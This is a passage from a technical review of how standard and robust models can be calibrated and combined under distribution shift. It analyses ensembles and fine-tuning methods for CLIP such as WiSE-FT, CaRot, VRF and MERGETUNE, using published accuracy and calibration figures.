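|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 | 60.7 | 76.1 | 15.4 | 63.2 | 77.5 | 14.3 |
| DomainNet | ≈55 | 68.9 | 13.6 | ≈87 | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 82.4 | 87.8 | 5.6 | 85.1 | 93.3 | 8.2 |
| Living-17 | 77.7 | 89.2 | 11.4 | 82.2 | 90.8 | 8.7 |
| LandCover | 55.7 | 72.0 | 16.4 | 60.4 | 66.0 | 6.5 |
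| Cropland | 85.6 | 92.8 | 7.4 | 89.8 | 94.1 | 5.0 |
| CelebA | 74.5 | 85.5 | 11.5 | 76.3 | 90.1 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 57.8 | 5.4 | 77.5 | 74.0 | 4.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.5 | 75.5 | 4.0 | 61.9 | 64.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 50.6 | 10.1 | 48.2 | 53.2 | 5.1 |
| iWildCam | 61.1 | 59.1 | 3.2 | 63.0 | 65.1 | 2.4 |
| MNLI | 65.5 | 77.0 | 13.2 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 4.2 |
| Waterbirds | 60.4 | 78.1 | 17.7 | 88.1 | 92.5 | 5.5 |
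| CivilComments | 56.8 | 80.1 | 23.3 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 6.3 |

The standard model is overconfident on thirteen of the fourteen shifts and the robust model on twelve. Much of the difference between their average ECEs comes from the three constructed shifts, where the standard model averages 18.1% and the robust model 5.3%. On the eleven natural shifts, the averages are closer, at 9.5% and 7.1%.

Calibrating on ID data usually reduced the OOD calibration error without removing it. It lowered the standard model's OOD ECE from 19.5% to 3.2% on iWildCam and from 24.7% to 16.4% on LandCover. On CelebA, however, it raised the standard model's OOD ECE from 7.6% to 11.5% and the robust model's from 2.7% to 14.0%. The robust model's ID and OOD figures on CelebA are hard to reconcile. Its ID ECE was only 1.8% before calibration, so the new temperature can have raised its mean ID confidence by about two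 points at most, but its mean OOD confidence must have risen by at least eleven points.

The confidences are mostly too high, but on thirteen of the fourteen shifts, the more accurate of the two models also has the higher mean confidence. The exception is LandCover, where the robust model is about 5 points more accurate than the standard one but 6 points less confident.

On Living-17, the standard model's signal does not vanish under the shift, as its accuracy already suggested and its confidence confirms. Its confidence falls from 97.0% on ID data to 89.2% on OOD data, but would be about 6% if it gave all 17 classes the same probability.

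### How the ensemble can still gain accuracy

If a shift makes both models overconfident by the same factor, their relative influence in a sum of logits remains correct, as the analysis of equally weakened signals showed. The LandCover results need a different explanation because the less accurate model is more confident there. An invented example with two classes and 100 OOD inputs provides one.

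| Inputs | Number | Standard confidence | Robust confidence | Standard right | Robust right | Ensemble right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 60 | 75% | 65% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Models disagree, standard more confident | 22 | 80% | 65% | 13 | 9 | 13 |
| Models disagree, robust more confident | 18 | 60% | 75% | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| All | 100 | 73% | 67% | 58 | 62 | 66 |

Both models are overconfident, and the standard model is more confident overall, though it is less accurate. The ensemble is still right more often than either model because when they disagree, the more confident one is usually right. With two classes, the ensemble beats the robust model whenever the standard model is right on more than half of the inputs where the two disagree and the standard model is more confident. If the standard model were right on only 9 of those 22 inputs and the robust model on 13, the ensemble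 would do worse than the robust model.

ECE and mean confidence do not show whether this condition holds, because each is computed on one model at a time. Kumar and colleagues conclude from LandCover that the ensemble does more than follow whichever model is more confident on average. The accuracy results fit this conclusion, but the ensemble beats the robust model on LandCover by only 0.4 points.

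### Underconfidence after averaging

Wu and Gales' inequality implies that an average of calibrated models is underconfident whenever it is more accurate than its members are on average. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2021) found the same tendency and also argued for calibrating after averaging.

We can see how a shift affects this underconfidence by averaging three models instead of two in the earlier two-class example, where the models are calibrated, have a constant confidence of 80%, and make independent errors. All three agree on 52% of ID inputs, where the average confidence is 80%. On the other 48%, two models disagree with the third, and the average confidence is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3, or 60%. The ensemble's mean confidence is therefore 70.4%, but the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

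In this hypothetical case, a shift lowers each model's accuracy to 65% while its confidence stays at 80%. The table also includes an ensemble that is scaled by one more temperature after averaging, chosen so that its mean confidence matches its accuracy on ID data.

| | ID accuracy | ID confidence | OOD accuracy | OOD confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 80.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
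| Average of three calibrated models | 89.6% | 70.4% | 71.8% | 66.4% |
| Same average with a further temperature | 89.6% | 89.6% | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The plain average is underconfident by 19 points on ID data but by only 5 on OOD data, because the individual models' overconfidence there offsets most of the effect of averaging. The further temperature corrects the ID confidence but leaves the ensemble overconfident by 14 points OOD.

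Roschewitz and colleagues tested ensembles of three models, drawn at random from those they had already trained. Temperature scaling each model before averaging always gave lower expected calibration error (ECE) under shift than temperature scaling the average. On in-distribution data, scaling the average was better on five of the eight tasks. Whichever order they used, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members were on average.

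Adding textures to the calibration data helped single models but often made ensembles worse, both ID and under shift, probably because textures and averaging each lower confidence and together lower it too much. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating each member on ordinary ID data before averaging, the order Kumar and colleagues use. However, the recommendation concerns calibration and comes from ensembles of models of the same general kind, so it does not show that this order gives the best accuracy when combining a standard model with a robust one.

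Training methods that soften the labels can cause a similar problem. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2021) found that ensembles and augmentation techniques such as mixup can each improve calibration alone but make it worse together, because both reduce confidence. In the example above, if each model's confidence were 75% instead of 80%, the ensemble's ID underconfidence would grow from 19 to 23 points. Similarly, in the uncalibrated ensembles of Roschewitz and colleagues, training members with label smoothing and entropy regularisation improved the ensemble's calibration under shift on every task, but often raised ID error.

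Roschewitz and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues as evidence that combining different calibrated models improves calibration, but Kumar and colleagues report calibration errors only for the individual models. Their figures still limit how overconfident the ensembles can be. By Wu and Gales' inequality, an ensemble's mean confidence is at most the average of its members' confidences. That average is 76.2% over the eleven natural shifts, and the ensembles' accuracy is 74.5%, so the ensembles are overconfident by at most 1.7 points on average, compared with 8.9 points for the standard models and 6.0 for the robust models. The limit can be much looser on a single shift, such as 12 points on Entity-30, and it does not rule out underconfidence.

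### A shared bound on two kinds of OOD error

*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) aims to improve both OOD accuracy and OOD calibration in a single model. It starts from a theorem that gives the same upper bound for an OOD calibration error and for a quantity that includes the OOD classification error.

The theorem covers tasks with two classes, labelled 0 and 1. Let h(x) be the model's probability for class 1, and let c(x) be the actual frequency of class 1 among inputs with the same prediction. The calibration error ε(h) is the average of (h(x) − c(x))², so it differs from ECE in squaring the gaps. With high probability,

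ε_ood(h) ≤ ε_id(h) + d/σ_min + Δ + sampling error,

E_ood[(h(x) − y)²] + E_ood[c(x)²] − 1 ≤ the same right-hand side.

Here d is the number of features the model uses, and σ_min is the smallest singular value of the features' correlation matrix on ID data. Δ is the lowest sum of ID and OOD error that any single model in the allowed class can reach. The developer cannot measure Δ without OOD data, and the sampling error shrinks as the number of ID examples grows. Training can change the other two terms, ε_id(h) and d/σ_min.

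The term ε_id(h) is the model's calibration error on ID data. The term d/σ_min measures how redundant the features are. For two features with correlation r, the singular values are 1 + r and 1 − r, so the term is 2 when r = 0 (σ_min = 1) and 20 when r = 0.9 (σ_min = 0.1). When nearly every cow in the training data stands on grass, the data contain little information about how to classify a cow on sand. Two models can then agree on almost all ID inputs and differ widely on OOD ones.

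The proof assumes that each feature has the same distribution ID and OOD, so that only the relations between features change. It also assumes that every pair of features follows a two-dimensional normal distribution, that the model's output is a sum of functions of single features, and that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

Lowering an upper bound on the error does not necessarily lower the error, and a model with a higher bound can have a lower error. The bound in this theorem is also too loose to exclude any model, however bad. Every entry on the diagonal of a correlation matrix is 1, so the singular values average 1 and the smallest, σ_min, is at most 1. The term d/σ_min is therefore at least d, which is at least 1, while neither left-hand side of the inequalities can exceed 1. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound seems quite loose and rely on experiments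 to support the method.

The inequality for classification is also weak because its left-hand side is never larger than the calibration error. It therefore follows from the inequality for calibration and guarantees nothing more about accuracy. For example, a model that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on every input is useless, but if the classes are equally common, the left-hand side is 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.5.

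To test the theory, Oh and colleagues trained 111 small networks on artificial data. A score that combined ID calibration error with 1/σ_min correlated strongly with both kinds of OOD error. Among the best networks of each type, penalties aimed at both terms reduced OOD ECE from 24.8% to 16.0%. These results support the two terms as useful guides, but they don't test the inequality, because the artificial shift changes the distributions of individual features, which the theorem assumes stay fixed. The reported values of σ_min are also above 2, which is impossible for the matrix in the theorem.

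### The fine-tuning method and its results

The method, CaRot, fine-tunes CLIP by training it to match each image with a phrase that names its class. This is a contrastive loss, the kind of objective that CLIP's original training used. CaRot adds two penalties:

loss = contrastive loss + 0.2 × ‖WᵀW − I‖² + 1.5 × distillation loss,

where W is the last layer of the image network and I is the identity matrix. The penalty on W discourages the layer from producing features that duplicate each other, which should raise σ_min. The distillation loss trains the network to reproduce the probabilities of a "teacher", a copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the weights during training. These probabilities are less extreme than targets of 0 and 1, and they vary with the difficulty of the image.

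Oh and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects. The table gives averages over these five OOD sets. It omits the temperature-scaled result for zero-shot CLIP because the published row is identical to another method's.

| Method | ID accuracy | ID ECE | OOD accuracy | OOD ECE | OOD ECE after temperature scaling |
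|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 5.7% | 58.4% | 7.4% | |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.5% | 8.8% | 57.5% | 21.9% | 12.6% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 82.5% | 5.1% | 59.9% | 14.7% | 9.8% |
| Contrastive loss alone | 82.7% | 6.4% | 59.4% | 18.4% | 12.2% |
| Lipsum-FT (ordinary loss plus a penalty linking images and text) | 83.3% | 3.8% | 61.0% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| CaRot | 83.1% | 4.7% | 62.5% | 7.9% | 9.3% |

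Among the five fine-tuned models, higher OOD accuracy always goes with lower OOD ECE, but zero-shot CLIP has the lowest OOD ECE of all despite being less accurate OOD than four of them. Fine-tuning it with the last layer trained first raises its OOD accuracy by 1.5 points and doubles its OOD ECE. Even CaRot, which is 4.2 points more accurate OOD, is slightly worse calibrated OOD than the zero-shot model it started from. This calibration gap is much larger with a smaller CLIP network, where CaRot and the zero-shot model have OOD ECEs of 17.1% and 9.6% but almost equal OOD accuracies of 42.7% and 42.5%.

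Temperature scaling on ID data removes much of CaRot's advantage in calibration. It lowers the OOD ECE of full fine-tuning by 9.3 points and brings the OOD ECE of the model whose last layer was trained first to within 0.5 points of CaRot's. But it raises the OOD ECE of CaRot and Lipsum-FT, the two fine-tuned models that were best calibrated OOD before scaling. It does not affect CaRot's lead in accuracy.

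Nearly all of CaRot's gain in calibration comes from distillation. Adding the penalty on duplicate features to the contrastive loss lowers OOD ECE from 18.4% to 18.0%, while adding distillation instead lowers it to 7.7%. Adding both gives 7.9%. The penalty helps accuracy slightly more, raising it by 0.3 points when added to distillation. The penalty therefore contributes little, although it is the part of the method that follows most directly from the term d/σ_min.

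Distillation strength also affects ID and OOD calibration differently. Increasing the distillation weight from 1 to 2 lowers OOD ECE from 10.0% to 7.8% but raises ID ECE from 3.9% to 6.3%, although the theorem suggests reducing ID calibration error.

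## Comparisons with other ways of combining models

An ID-calibrated ensemble runs two networks on every input, whereas WiSE-FT, a weight-space ensemble, runs only one. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, developed WiSE-FT mainly for CLIP, which tends to gain ID accuracy but lose OOD accuracy when fine-tuned. Most later comparisons of ways to combine models also use CLIP, with ImageNet as the ID data.

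### Averaging weights

WiSE-FT has two steps. The developer fine-tunes CLIP in the usual way, then averages each weight of the fine-tuned network with the same weight of the zero-shot network. If θ₀ stands for the zero-shot weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the combined model is

f(x; (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁),

where the mixing coefficient α is the fine-tuned model's share. The averaging happens once, before the model goes into use, so the result costs no more to run than either original.

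Averaging the weights of two networks requires each weight to have a counterpart in the other network. Zero-shot CLIP classifies images by comparing them with phrases that describe the classes. Once the classes are fixed, the lists of numbers that CLIP computes for these phrases are fixed too, and they can serve as the weights of a last layer, with one list per class. This layer matches the last layer of a fine-tuned classifier, so every weight has a counterpart.

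But a shared architecture isn't sufficient. Wortsman and colleagues note that averaging all the layers of two networks typically gives accuracy no better than that of random weights. Averaging can work when the networks share part of their training, as a fine-tuned model and its zero-shot original do. In the toy network that computes a × b × x, averaging a = b = 1 with a = b = −1 gave zero for every input. If fine-tuning instead moves the weights from a = b = 1 to a = b = 1.2, the averaged network has a = b = 1.1 and returns 1.21x, which is close to the 1.22x obtained by averaging the two networks' outputs.

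When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the two kinds of ensemble coincide. Write g(x) for the features that both models share, and W₀ and W₁ for their last layers. Then

g(x)·[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α) g(x)·W₀ + α g(x)·W₁,

so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the logits. In this case, temperatures cost nothing extra to apply. Dividing a model's logits by T is the same as dividing its last layer by T, so one network with the last layer W₀/T₀ + W₁/T₁ would compute the sum of the calibrated logits.

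Wortsman and colleagues report OOD accuracy 4 to 6 points above that of earlier methods on five shifted test sets, and a gain of 1.6 points on ImageNet. They also compared their method, with α = 0.5, to the fine-tuned model on six other shifts. OOD accuracy rose by 3.5 points on the FMoW satellite images, 6.2 on iWildCam, 1.7 and 2.1 on two re-collected versions of CIFAR-10, and 9.0 and 23.2 on two sets of video frames, while ID accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points.

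They recommend α = 0.5 when the developer knows nothing else about the problem. One reason to average is that small changes in the fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rate, greatly affected OOD accuracy, and ID accuracy did not show which settings were best.

### The mixing coefficient

Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024) measured a drawback of using a fixed coefficient in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*. They combined zero-shot and fine-tuned versions of CLIP ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP network, and varied the coefficient α in steps of 0.1. OOD accuracy is the average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

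| Fine-tuned model's share, α | Averaged probabilities, ID | Averaged probabilities, OOD | Averaged weights, ID | Averaged weights, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3 | 58.4 | 68.3 | 58.4 |
| 0.2 | 75.4 | 61.1 | 76.4 | 62.5 |
| 0.3 | 78.6 | 61.8 | 78.9 | 63.3 |
| 0.4 | 81.0 | 61.6 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 82.2 | 60.2 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.6 | 82.1 | 58.1 | 82.4 | 61.9 |
| 0.7 | 81.8 | 56.4 | 82.5 | 60.6 |
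| 0.8 | 81.6 | 55.1 | 82.5 | 58.9 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3 | 53.7 | 81.3 | 53.7 |

For averaged probabilities, a coefficient of 0.5 gives the best ID accuracy and 0.3 gives the best OOD accuracy. Choosing 0.3 lowers ID accuracy by 3.6 points from its best, and choosing 0.5 lowers OOD accuracy by 1.6 points. For averaged weights, ID accuracy is highest at 0.7 or 0.8, and OOD accuracy is highest at 0.4.

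Zhu and colleagues conclude that ensembles with a fixed coefficient do not solve the ID-OOD trade-off, but their standard is stricter than the two inequalities that Kumar and colleagues use. An equal average of the probabilities reaches 82.2% ID, against 81.3% for the fine-tuned model, and 60.2% OOD, against 58.4% for the zero-shot model. It therefore satisfies both inequalities on average and falls short only of the best accuracy that another coefficient could achieve.

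The results are less favourable on individual test sets, where averaging probabilities with equal shares is less accurate than the zero-shot model on ImageNet-A (46.8% against 50.1%) and ImageNet-R (76.7% against 77.6%). Averaging weights with α = 0.5, Wortsman and colleagues' default, is at least as accurate as the better original model on ImageNet and all five shifted sets.

Tuning on ID data gives a worse result. Between α = 0.6 and α = 0.8, the ID accuracy of the averaged weights changes by only 0.1 points, while OOD accuracy falls by 3.0. A search for the highest ID accuracy does not detect this loss, and Kumar and colleagues found the same problem with ID-tuned coefficients. Zhu and colleagues chose the coefficients for their main comparison this way, and their published result for averaged weights, 82.5% ID and 60.6% OOD, corresponds to α = 0.7. With α = 0.6, ID accuracy would have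 been 0.1 points lower and OOD accuracy 1.3 points higher.

### A separate coefficient for each input

Zhu and colleagues propose Variance Reduction Fine-tuning (VRF), which gives the fine-tuned model more weight on inputs where the zero-shot model is likely to fail. Before use, VRF collects the training images that the fine-tuned model classifies correctly and the zero-shot model gets wrong. It stores the fine-tuned model's features for these images as the zero-shot failure set.

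For a new image, VRF finds the distance d from the image's features to the k-th nearest member of this set, with k equal to 0.1% of the set's size. Using the k-th nearest member instead of the nearest makes the distance less sensitive to a single mislabelled image. All the features have length 1, so d lies between 0 and 2. The fine-tuned model's share and the combined probabilities are

ω(x) = 1 / (1 + exp((d(x) − a)/b)),

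p(x) = ω(x) p_ft(x) + (1 − ω(x)) p_zs(x).

The constants a and b set where the share passes one half and how quickly it changes. Zhu and colleagues chose both by accuracy on ID validation data and used the shifted test sets only for evaluation.

With a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, the fine-tuned model's share is 0.86 at a distance of 0.4, 0.70 at 1.0, 0.50 at 1.5 and 0.45 at 1.63. The most extreme test images that Zhu and colleagues display have distances from 0.40 to 1.63, so with these values the zero-shot model's share barely exceeds one half. The nearest images mostly show closely related species, such as kinds of newt and butterfly, which fine-tuning teaches a network to tell apart. The farthest include tattoos, cartoons and sketches, which the zero-shot model handles better.

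### The variance argument

Zhu and colleagues justify the method by treating each model's probability for a class as the true probability plus an error. They assume that the errors have no constant bias and that the two models' errors are independent. If the error variances on some input are V_ft and V_zs, and the fine-tuned model has share g, the combined error has variance

g² V_ft + (1 − g)² V_zs.

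This is smallest when

g = V_zs / (V_zs + V_ft),

so each model should have more influence where the other is less reliable. Suppose V_ft = 1 and V_zs = 3 on half the inputs, and the reverse on the other half. The best fixed share is one half, which gives a variance of (1 + 3)/4 = 1 everywhere. With shares of 3/4 and 1/4 chosen for each input, the variance is 9/16 + 3/16 = 0.75.

The next step of the argument is less rigorous. Zhu and colleagues replace the ratio of variances with the ratio of the models' accuracies, which they describe as proportional to the best share. If error rates stand in for the variances, the accuracy ratio isn't proportional to that share. Suppose the fine-tuned model is right 90% of the time and the zero-shot model 80%. The accuracy ratio is 1.125, and the formula gives the fine-tuned model a share of 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. With accuracies of 50% and 40%, the ratio rises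 to 1.25, but the share falls to 0.6/1.1, or 0.55.

The better support for VRF comes from Zhu and colleagues' finding, when they grouped test images by distance, that the fine-tuned model's accuracy relative to the zero-shot model's fell steadily as the distance grew, both on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. When they measured distance to the whole training set instead, relative accuracy first rose and then fell, and the combined model was less accurate. CLIP already classifies about two thirds of ImageNet correctly without fine-tuning, so closeness to a training image is little help in deciding which model to trust.

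Independence is also doubtful, because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model. With a covariance C between the two errors, the best share becomes

g = (V_zs − C) / (V_zs + V_ft − 2C).

For V_ft = 1 and V_zs = 3, increasing C from 0 to 0.5 raises the fine-tuned model's share from 0.75 to 0.83, and at C = 1 the zero-shot model should have no influence. Errors common to both models can't cancel, so there is less reason to include the weaker model. Zhu and colleagues estimated this corrected share on the ImageNet test sets and found that it also fell with distance.

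### Results for VRF

The table compares the methods on CLIP ViT-B/16, with coefficients tuned on ID data. Kumar and colleagues also used the CIFAR-10 to STL and Entity-30 shifts.

| Method | ImageNet, ID | ImageNet, OOD | CIFAR-10, ID | STL, OOD | Entity-30, ID | Entity-30, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.4 | 90.1 | 98.4 | 68.3 | 68.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 53.7 | 98.6 | 96.1 | 96.9 | 68.2 |
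| Averaged weights | 82.5 | 60.6 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 71.9 |
| Averaged probabilities | 82.2 | 60.2 | 98.6 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 71.5 |
| VRF | 82.3 | 61.8 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 72.7 |

VRF has the highest OOD accuracy on all three, and its ID accuracy is within 0.2 points of the best. On STL, it is the only combination at least as accurate as the zero-shot model. It also had higher OOD accuracy than averaged probabilities when Zhu and colleagues trained the last layer before the whole network (62.4% against 60.9% on the ImageNet shifts) and when they fine-tuned with a contrastive loss (64.0% against 62.8%).

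VRF's lead over averaged probabilities is evidence for choosing a share for each input, because averaged probabilities don't reach both 82% ID and 61% OOD with any fixed coefficient in the earlier table. Its lead over averaged weights on ImageNet is weaker evidence, since it depends on how Zhu and colleagues chose the coefficient. With α = 0.6, averaged weights match VRF at 82.4% ID and 61.9% OOD, and they need one network instead of two.

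VRF also requires the developer to keep the stored features, and the search for neighbours takes about 1.8 milliseconds per image. The extra network adds little overhead when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, because both models then share the same features. In that version, VRF reached 79.8% ID and 58.5% OOD accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.9% and 57.8% for a fixed coefficient.

VRF also loses some OOD accuracy because it has no OOD labels to tune on. When Zhu and colleagues chose a and b separately on each test set, average OOD accuracy rose from 61.8% to 62.9%. They also warn that the method may fail on tasks far from CLIP's pretraining data, where the zero-shot model contributes little.

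### Sending each input to one model

One alternative to mixing is to send ID inputs to the fine-tuned model and OOD inputs to the zero-shot model. This needs an OOD detector, which scores how typical each input looks and compares the score with a threshold. Zhu and colleagues tested five detectors, with thresholds usually set so that 95% of ID inputs count as ID.

| Score | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
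|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted probability | 81.5 | 57.3 |
| Energy (overall size of the logits) | 81.0 | 57.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance (distance adjusted for how features vary together) | 81.0 | 57.7 |
| Distance to near neighbours in the training data | 80.8 | 58.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 81.1 | 58.4 |
| VRF, for comparison | 82.3 | 61.8 |

The best detectors are less accurate than VRF by more than a point ID and by 3.4 points OOD. Better detection wouldn't close the gap, because a perfect detector would only match the fine-tuned model's ID accuracy (81.3%) and the zero-shot model's OOD accuracy (58.4%), and the detectors in the table already come close to both.

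Some of the detectors' mistakes improve accuracy. ImageNet-V2 counts as OOD, so correct routing would use the zero-shot model and give 61.9% accuracy. The fine-tuned model is 8.7 points more accurate on that set, and the detectors reached 70.4% to 71.1% by mistakenly routing inputs to it.

Zhu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Routing uses nothing from the rejected model, and ordinary detectors measure distance from all the ID data instead of from the zero-shot model's failures. One of their tests points to the first reason. They replaced VRF's gradual weighting with a switch that used the fine-tuned model below a certain distance from the failure set and the zero-shot model above it. Accuracy dropped to 81.3% ID and 58.4% OOD, no better than routing with an ordinary detector. The failure set was the same, so the loss came from choosing one model instead of mixing two.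 Unlike routing, mixing can correct some errors that both models make, for the reason given in the voting theory.

### Where ID-calibrated ensembles stand

None of these comparisons includes an ID-calibrated ensemble. Zhu and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues for output-space ensembles, but they test a weighted average of the models' probabilities without a separate temperature for each model. They describe temperature scaling only for the check on correlated errors. On ImageNet, their tuned coefficient was 0.5, so the output-space baseline there is an equal-weight, uncalibrated average.

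An indirect comparison is possible because Kumar and colleagues used three of the same shifted test sets. Their zero-shot model appears to be the same network as Zhu and colleagues', since the two models' accuracies on ImageNet and these three sets differ by at most 0.1 points. The fine-tuned models clearly differ. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Mean of the three shifts |
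|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, Kumar and colleagues | 81.7 | 71.5 | 52.4 | 40.5 | 54.8 |
| ID-calibrated ensemble | 82.0 | 73.2 | 77.9 | 52.3 | 67.8 |
| Fine-tuned, Zhu and colleagues | 81.3 | 70.6 | 65.6 | 45.1 | 60.4 |
| Averaged probabilities, α = 0.5 | 82.2 | 72.0 | 76.7 | 50.6 | 66.4 |
| Averaged weights, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 53.9 | 68.5 |
| VRF | 82.3 | 72.1 | 78.7 | 52.9 | 67.9 |

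The ID-calibrated ensemble is about as accurate as VRF on the shifted sets and 0.3 points behind on ImageNet, although its fine-tuned member is much worse under shift. It needs no failure set or neighbour search. Like VRF, it varies the balance between the models from input to input, but it uses their confidence instead of a distance.

Kumar and colleagues' uncalibrated average scored 67.6% on the same three shifts, so calibration added only 0.2 points. Most of the difference between the two output-space ensembles must therefore come from their fine-tuned members, and the comparison doesn't show that calibration helps as much as VRF's distances. A direct test would be to fit temperatures to Zhu and colleagues' two models on ID data, then compare the calibrated ensemble with VRF and with averaged weights.

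### Continued training: MERGETUNE

Researchers have also tried to get the benefits of two models by training just one. In *MERGETUNE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the zero-shot weights w₁ and the fine-tuned weights w₂ and train a third set, w, that should keep what both have learned. They look for a w that has linear mode connectivity with each original model, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight lines from w to w₁ and from w to w₂.

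For the line to the fine-tuned model, they can measure the loss directly on the fine-tuning data. The line to the zero-shot model would need the loss on CLIP's pretraining data, which isn't public. They replace it with an approximation. If the pretraining loss is at a minimum at w₁ and curves equally, by an amount μ, in every direction, then a point a fraction α of the way from w₁ to w has a loss of about

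L₁(w₁) + (μα²/2) ‖w − w₁‖².

Averaged over the line, the added loss is μ/6 times the squared distance between w and w₁. The training objective is therefore

L₂(w) + λ‖w − w₁‖² + β × (average of L₂ along the line from w₂ to w),

where L₂ is the fine-tuning loss, and λ and β are constants. In practice, five points on the line are enough to estimate the average.

The two penalties do different jobs. Wang and colleagues removed each in turn in a separate experiment on eleven data sets, where the model learned some classes from a few examples and then had to recognise others it had not trained on. With both penalties, accuracy was 82.1% on the trained classes and 73.6% on the new ones. Removing the distance penalty cut accuracy on the new classes to 61.9%. Removing the average along the line left it at 73.6% but lowered accuracy on the trained classes to 80.7%. Staying close to the zero-shot weights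 thus accounts for nearly all of the retained knowledge. (New classes are a different problem from a shift with the same labels.)

Wang and colleagues also tested MERGETUNE on ImageNet and the same five shifts, again with CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Networks run per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 53.7 | 1 |
| Averaged weights | 82.5 | 60.6 | 1 |
| VRF | 82.3 | 61.7 | 2 |
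| MERGETUNE | 82.3 | 62.3 | 1 |
| MERGETUNE, then averaged with the zero-shot weights | 82.2 | 62.9 | 1 |

MERGETUNE is 0.6 points more accurate OOD than VRF at the same ID accuracy, and takes half as much compute to run. Two general methods for merging networks without further training, TIES and DARE, reached only 60.3% and 53.4% OOD accuracy.

The weight-averaging baseline is again the ID-tuned one. Its figures match those of Zhu and colleagues almost exactly, so their results for other coefficients allow a fairer comparison. Interpolating linearly between their results for α = 0.5 and α = 0.6 suggests that ordinary weight averaging would reach about 62.1% OOD at MERGETUNE's ID accuracy. The OOD gain is then about 0.2 points from continued training, and about 0.6 points for the version with a further average. In Zhu and colleagues' results, plain weight averaging with α = 0.5 also beats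 zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet and all five shifted sets, although Wang and colleagues say their method is the first to beat zero-shot CLIP in all cases.

In a separate study with almost the same baseline, BANG improved OOD accuracy by 1.9 points over ordinary weight averaging, a larger gain than MERGETUNE's in this comparison.

MERGETUNE trains only on ID data, but Wang and colleagues don't say which data they used to choose λ, β and the final mixing coefficient for the ImageNet test, so its OOD results may not be fully comparable with VRF's. In an experiment that trained only CLIP's text prompts, MERGETUNE with five points on the line took about three times as long to train as the base method, and with ten points it took five times as long. The baselines don't include a temperature-calibrated ensemble.

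### Keeping the outputs close instead of the weights

MERGETUNE's distance penalty is the same for weight changes of equal size in any direction, but some of these changes affect the outputs much more than others. In the toy network a × b × x, moving from a = b = 1 to a = 2 and b = 0.5 gives a squared distance of 1.25 and leaves every output unchanged. Moving to a = b = 1.5 gives a squared distance of 0.5 but multiplies every output by 2.25.

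Yuan and colleagues therefore penalise changes in a model's outputs. Ideally, they would keep the fine-tuned model's outputs close to the pretrained model's on OOD images. Since the developer has none, they simulate them by applying random alterations to the ID training images. For each training image x and its altered version x̃, their loss is

classification loss + λ₁ ‖f(x̃) − f₀(x̃)‖² + λ₂ KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)),

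averaged over the images, where f is the model in training and f₀ the pretrained one. The first penalty keeps the model close to the pretrained one on the altered images. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it penalises the model for changing its prediction when the image is altered.

One experiment compared ways of measuring distance by moving a pretrained CLIP network equally far along ten random directions, chosen according to its weights, its features, its logits or its outputs as a function. OOD accuracy held up most consistently when the directions were chosen according to the network's outputs as a function. In training, the first penalty helped OOD accuracy more than the second, and using both helped most.

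Yuan and colleagues report that their method has higher ID accuracy than the fine-tuned model and higher OOD accuracy than the pretrained model for all four CLIP networks they tried. If so, a single network meets both of Kumar and colleagues' conditions on average. But they compare it only with zero-shot CLIP and other ways of fine-tuning one network, so we can't tell from their experiments whether it beats an ensemble. The altered images are also a limited substitute for a real shift. Random changes to a photograph of a cow in a pasture still leave a cow on grass, so the model can't learn about cows on sand from them.

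### Combining language models under changed class frequencies

The CLIP experiments keep the classes and change the images. When a language model classifies text, the kinds of text may instead stay the same while their proportions change, for example when complaints become more common. Kumar and colleagues warned that a calibrated ensemble can do worse than its robust member when class frequencies change substantially. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026) designed a method for this case in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*. It takes a weighted average of the probabilities from eight language models, including Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-4B.

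To choose the weights, they first measure the ensemble's average Brier score on each class and call it the risk for that class. They then set a target risk τ, somewhat above the ensemble's risk at the original class frequencies. The ensemble's fragility is the smallest number κ for which

risk at frequencies q ≤ τ + κ × KL(q ‖ original frequencies)

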